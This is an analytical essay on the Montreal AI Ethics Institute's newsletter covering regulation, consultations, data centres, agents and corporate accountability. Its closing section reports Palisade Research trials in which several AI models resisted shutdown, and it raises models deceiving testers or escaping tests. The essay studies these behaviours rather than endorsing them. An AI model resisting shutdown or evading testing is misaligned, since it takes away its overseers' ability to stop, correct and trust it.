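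Muldoon and Raekstad find this power in three parts of the work. The company controls information, so workers often cannot negotiate, see their own data or tell whether a message came from a person. It watches their performance around the clock and lets customers' ratings strongly affect them. It also assigns jobs and sets pay. Although it advertises flexible hours, it influences when people work by raising rates at busy times.

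Better pay would therefore not be enough. A company that promises to treat its couriers well still has power over them and can change its mind, so Muldoon and Raekstad advise scepticism about "voluntary pledges by tech companies". The same objection applies to the industry ethics Wright had recommended three months earlier, but Wright does not make the connection.

Wright calls the paper "illuminating and frightening". He regrets that workers can no longer bargain with a fellow human being and now face "an automated brick wall". This misses part of the paper's argument, because a human manager with the same unchecked power would dominate the couriers just as much. Having a human to talk to would help most if workers could also contest a decision before someone independent of the company, or bargain together over the rules. Wright's summary calls for systemic change but describes no such arrangement.

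Management by algorithm has since spread beyond gig work. *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes software that takes over managers' tasks, from hiring to firing, and employers who use sophisticated tools against unions.

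## Regulation, companies and public power in the newsletter, 2024 to 2026

Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute with Renjie Butalid, died on 30 September 2024, aged 31. Butalid, who had been building a start-up in digital assets and risk management, returned to lead the institute. In a signed foreword to Volume 7 of the institute's State of AI Ethics Report, published in November 2025, Butalid recalls that policymakers and technologists dominated the discussion of AI in 2018. The founders started the Brief to bring in the people whose lives AI would shape.

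On 23 December 2024 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute continued the newsletter with edition 154, which covered chatbots and loneliness among other subjects, and two weeks later it published a review of the year. Edition 160, in March 2025, marked a change of emphasis. According to its summary, automated decisions had long carried risks, but people were now seeing the harms. In April the institute sent out a special edition in Gupta's honour, two days before a memorial gathering in Montreal.

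These editions are unsigned and give the institute's positions.

### Pledges and consultations

The institute set out its view of regulation most fully in the summer of 2025, after Canada hosted the G7 summit of rich democracies. Instead of a single communiqué, the leaders issued several short statements, including one on AI and prosperity. In *The AI Ethics Brief #167* (2025), the editors respond that governments must turn such pledges into enforceable protections for privacy, transparency and labour rights, and give people a way to seek redress, because the G7's plans still depend on companies reporting on themselves. They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which is binding.

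The editors also emphasize a newspaper's finding that words such as "inclusion" and "hope" had vanished from the G7's texts. This is weak evidence, since leaders who write a few short statements on chosen subjects will leave out many words. In their main argument, the editors cite their own earlier claim that market pressure and public demand have made responsible AI a business necessity, yet they object that the G7's plans rely on market incentives. They don't explain how much the market can be trusted to do.

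In October 2025, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, opened a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy (Attard-Frost, *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*). The public could answer an online survey, while a task force of 28 experts wrote reports. The institute titled edition 175 "When Consultation Becomes Theatre". Butalid's foreword to Volume 7 gives the reasoning, which is that in a 30-day sprint civil society groups must volunteer their expertise, while companies have policy staff and lobbying budgets. Butalid had published a signed essay on the subject, *Beyond Consultation* (Butalid, 2025), a month before the consultation opened.

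The Centre for Free Expression also joined 40 other organisations and more than 120 individuals in an open letter asking the government to move the deadline to 2 February 2026 and appoint a more representative task force (*CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation*, 2025). At least one critic, Blair Attard-Frost, was not independent of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, having also contributed to Volume 7. Most of the readers whose comments the institute published under edition 175 agreed with the edition, and one took the 30 days as a sign that the government had already made up its mind.

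To prove that the consultation was only for show, the critics would need evidence that the replies changed nothing. The short deadline is not enough, because ministers may simply have been in a hurry. The complaint about unequal resources is stronger, because it holds even if the minister read every reply. The timing also supports the critics, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute covered the finished strategy in edition 192, on 8 June 2026, four months after the deadline the open letter had proposed. Officials needed some of that time to read the replies and write the strategy, but they could probably have given the public more than 30 days.

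The institute judged the strategy in that edition's title, "Canada Has a National AI Strategy. The Hard Questions Come Next." In the summary, it names adoption and sovereignty as the subjects and says the strategy leaves questions for later. Sovereignty here means a country's control over the AI, computers and data it relies on. Butalid had asked in Volume 7 whether a country like Canada could keep its own standards while the superpowers put technological dominance ahead of safety. A strategy that promotes AI use before answering that question could leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

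The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distrusts consultations but still takes part in official processes. Its *AI Policy Corner* page links to the institute's opening statement to a Canadian parliamentary committee that was studying the use of AI to set prices.

### Who regulates the state?

Edition 178, from late 2025, presented the part of Volume 7 on social justice and equity. That part covers disinformation, algorithmic justice, surveillance and the environment, and includes "Algorithmic Justice vs. State Power" and a piece on challenging AI that public bodies are told to use. The edition also had a column on a Ukrainian government white paper about regulating AI.

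Grouping these subjects presents regulation as a matter of justice for people with little power, and the state as a possible offender as well as a regulator. This complicates the call for enforceable rules, because a government that uses AI to watch its residents may write strict rules for companies and exempt itself. People therefore also need courts or other bodies that can overrule it. But the chapters express their own authors' views, and the institute's choice to feature them is only indirect evidence of its position.

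Under the edition, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published comments from readers who doubted that AI could be regulated. One challenged the institute to explain how anyone could do it, and another thought it seemed impossible. The European law partly answers them because it already bans some uses, but the existence of a ban does not show that it is enforced. The editors had acknowledged this in edition 167, writing that frameworks are "only as strong as their enforcement" and their legitimacy among the people they affect.

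### Rules that arrive late

In July 2026, edition 195, "When the Rules Arrive Late", discussed the burdens of AI in particular places. According to the institute's summary, the people who bear these burdens are writing the rules afterwards, in council chambers and courtrooms.

In edition 167, the editors had explained how this happens, using data centres as an example. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, had approved a $3.6 billion data centre on 290 acres. The developer had to create 75 permanent jobs at $75,000 a year and expected to hire about 5,000 construction workers. That is $48 million of investment for each permanent job. The editors acknowledge that the tax revenue can pay for schools and repairs, but they weigh it against the water and electricity the servers use, the noise, and the small number of lasting jobs.

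They conclude that organised residents are a critical check on developers, who need local approval and may have less bargaining power than they let on. In Peculiar, Missouri, local opposition blocked a $1.5 billion project. In Santiago, Chile, residents facing a long drought protested against a Google data centre and hired an environmental lawyer. Google agreed to use less water, and a tribunal ruled that the environmental agency had mishandled the approval, so the company had to restart its plans.

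The opponents had some success in these cases, which may not be typical. A county with a large budget deficit has little bargaining power, and a developer that loses in one town can try the next. Local resistance can improve a particular project, but only a wider law could set a minimum standard for every county before developers arrive.

In the same edition, the editors take a similar view of a warning by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could remove up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 20% within five years. They note that opinions differ on whether this is realistic, but they focus more on a bill then before the United States Congress that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban would have reduced oversight just as companies were speeding up. The Senate removed it from the bill that July.

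### What nobody had to do

The institute has followed the military use of AI closely. The summary of edition 185, "When AI Goes to War" (3 March 2026), mentions the politics of procurement, meaning what armies buy and on what terms, and a widening gap in governance. Edition 201, from October 2026, included an item on how American AI security had come to rely on private firms. Both raise the concern that decisions about force and security may depend on contracts that the public has no part in.

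Two weeks after the edition on war, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentioned both "Anthropic's values test" and "the accountability frameworks we still need to build" in its summary of edition 186. In February, the editors had discussed Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its AI model to have. The summary suggests that a company with good values still needs to be held accountable from outside. A company can rewrite its own principles, a weakness that Wright had reported in 2022 from Muldoon and Raekstad's paper on gig work.

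Edition 196, "No One Was Required to Count", from 4 August 2026, applies this thinking to two companies, starting with Anthropic and its destruction of books. According to a federal court's *Order on Fair Use*, the company bought printed books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and kept the files in a central library from which it chose texts to train its models. The OECD's *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, puts the number of books in the millions and says they included rare works.

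The OECD entry also misleadingly says that this practice led to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The court found that scanning the purchased books was fair use, and the settlement concerned copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites. The institute's summary is more accurate in saying that the law had "no reason to tally" the destroyed books, because copyright law restricts copying and generally lets the owner of an ordinary book throw it away.

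The loss of a rare book might matter, though the loss of one copy of a common paperback hardly does. Without a tally, outsiders cannot tell how many rare books there were. The best argument for the institute's position is that people cannot contest a loss if nobody has to record it. A modest rule would be enough, such as a duty to check for scarce editions before cutting books up.

The second case is an OpenAI evaluation, a test of an AI system, that in the institute's words "no one was required to contain". The editors again object to a missing duty. But an uncontained test is a very different danger from a missing record, because only the test could do damage while it is still running.

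### Refusing AI, and being represented by it

A month earlier, in edition 194, the institute had drawn on three new reports about the concentration of power over AI and concluded that participation "has to include the right to refuse". This goes further than its complaint about the Canadian consultation, because even with a longer deadline and a fairer task force, people might be asked only how to introduce a system, with no chance to reject it.

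Refusal is easiest when it affects one person. A patient can decline an AI note-taker and still see the doctor, if the doctor is willing to take notes. Someone who claims benefits can refuse an automated assessment only if the office pays staff to do it by hand. A resident cannot individually refuse a data centre next door, because the neighbours have to decide together, and some of them may want the jobs. The institute's summary leaves open who would decide in such a case, and Ubuntu has the same practical difficulty.

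AI agents, which carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as buying a ticket or answering email, also raise the question of consent. The title of edition 202, "Delegated by Default", suggests that people may hand over decisions because of how a product is set up, without having chosen to. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had touched on this in February 2026, when edition 183 covered health data and "root permissions", which give a program full control of a computer.

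Even an agent with permission to act may do something its user did not agree to. In November 2026 the institute published a column by Meng Shi, a philosophy student at Purdue University, on authorised agents that act on unverified memory, described in the title as a gap in an American standards initiative. If a woman lets an agent renew her insurance, and it relies on an old note that she owns a car she has since sold, she has agreed to the renewal but not to paying to insure the car.

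Edition 202 pairs agents with a national advisory council. The pairing is partly useful, since both act for people who may have had no say. But the woman can switch off her agent, while a citizen who dislikes a council has to persuade the government to change it.

### Wright as an editor of Volumes 7 and 8

Wright edited Volume 7 with Butalid and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who runs a consultancy on AI ethics and research governance. Its subtitle refers to "Community-Centered Solutions". Butalid writes in the foreword that the people who live with AI should help govern it, and that the volume should look more at what is happening in practice than at abstract principles. The examples are cooperatives whose members control their own data, Indigenous frameworks for data sovereignty, and experiments by city governments. Butalid says these models work but gives no results there to support this.

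Some chapters give firmer examples. One covers the first collective agreements to protect Canadian performers from AI, and another describes how medical unions and professional bodies are trying to regain oversight of AI in healthcare. Collective agreements bind employers, unlike the advice Wright gave companies in 2021. In an article for Innovating Canada, Baritugo, who heads the institute's marketing, and a colleague describe the volume as turning from billion-dollar investments to questions such as how AI changes a voice actor's working day. The institute also says in a press release that AI should assist human labour and creativity, not replace them.

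Butalid also cites a study that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI literacy, and calls this a democratic deficit. Literacy may help people take part, but it would not have solved the problem with the consultation, because the organisations that signed the open letter understood the subject well enough and wanted more time and a different task force.

Volume 8, from November 2026, has a harsher title, "Power, Fracture, Resistance". AIhub reports that its contributors examine who holds power over AI, where governance falls short, and how communities try to influence decisions. It quotes Butalid asking whether safeguards work in practice and whether the people affected have "meaningful authority to challenge those decisions". The chapter titles also show the change from 2025. "The expanding surveillance state" replaced "AI Surveillance, Privacy, and Human Rights", and a chapter on data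 centres and communities replaced one on the environmental impact of AI.

The two volumes contain little signed writing that shows Wright's own opinions. The three introductory pieces in Volume 7 are by Butalid, the philosopher Marianna Ganapini and Daniel Schiff of Purdue. Volume 8 opens with four pieces, including one on building a shared evidence base and one on what resistance looks like now. Butalid and Wright's list of contributors to that volume does not connect Wright to a particular piece.

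The contributors to Volume 8 include members of a film workers' union, researchers from the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies helped to found. They are unlikely to agree on how far to trust those companies, so they could hardly all share an editor's views.

### Loss of control as a question of accountability

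The Brief does cover the danger that people might lose control of an AI system and be unable to correct it or switch it off. Edition 167 has a note on tests by Palisade Research, which ran 100 trials on each of several leading models to see whether they would resist being shut down. When the researchers explicitly told the models to shut down, OpenAI's Codex-mini resisted 12 times, its o3 model 7 times and its o4-mini once. Without that instruction, all three resisted more often, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also began to resist, 3 and 9 times respectively.

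The editors treat this as a practical problem with training. They report Palisade's suggestion that the models were trying to finish their tasks rather than to survive, perhaps because training had rewarded them for getting around obstacles. On this view, developers should design better incentives, and the edition's overview adds that enforceable controls matter as much. The editors also write that the behaviour seems specific to certain training methods rather than inevitable. That may be right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, since models from three companies behaved this way. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish a task is also as hard to stop as one that wants to survive.

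Elsewhere, the institute tends to discuss technical events in terms of who is responsible. In edition 196 it asks who had to contain OpenAI's test, and in edition 199 it treats a disputed mathematical proof as a question of credit. Volume 7 had a chapter on the differences between AI safety, AI alignment and AI ethics, which included a piece on Singapore's practical approach to safety. None of the 17 chapter titles that AIhub lists for Volume 8 mentions safety or alignment, though the title of the chapter on agents includes the phrase "accountability at speed".

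A serious objection to this focus on power is that it could leave the newsletter's readers poorly prepared to judge the dangers of the models themselves. Even if Canada had consulted everyone fairly, residents could veto data centres, and every company published full records, a powerful model might still deceive the people testing it or break out of a test. Engineers would not learn how to prevent this from public participation, and the right to refuse is little help to someone harmed by a system that other people chose to run. If the worst outcomes are irreversible, holding a company to account afterwards comes too late.

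The institute never replies to the objection directly, but its texts contain the beginnings of an answer. Companies decide what to reward in training, how long to test and whether to release a model, and these decisions depend partly on the law and the market. Edition 167 makes this connection by pairing incentives with enforceable controls. A legal duty to contain dangerous tests, which edition 196 implies, would also reduce a technical risk before anyone was harmed. But to enforce that duty, a regulator would need engineers to determine whether the containment could hold a model that was trying to escape.
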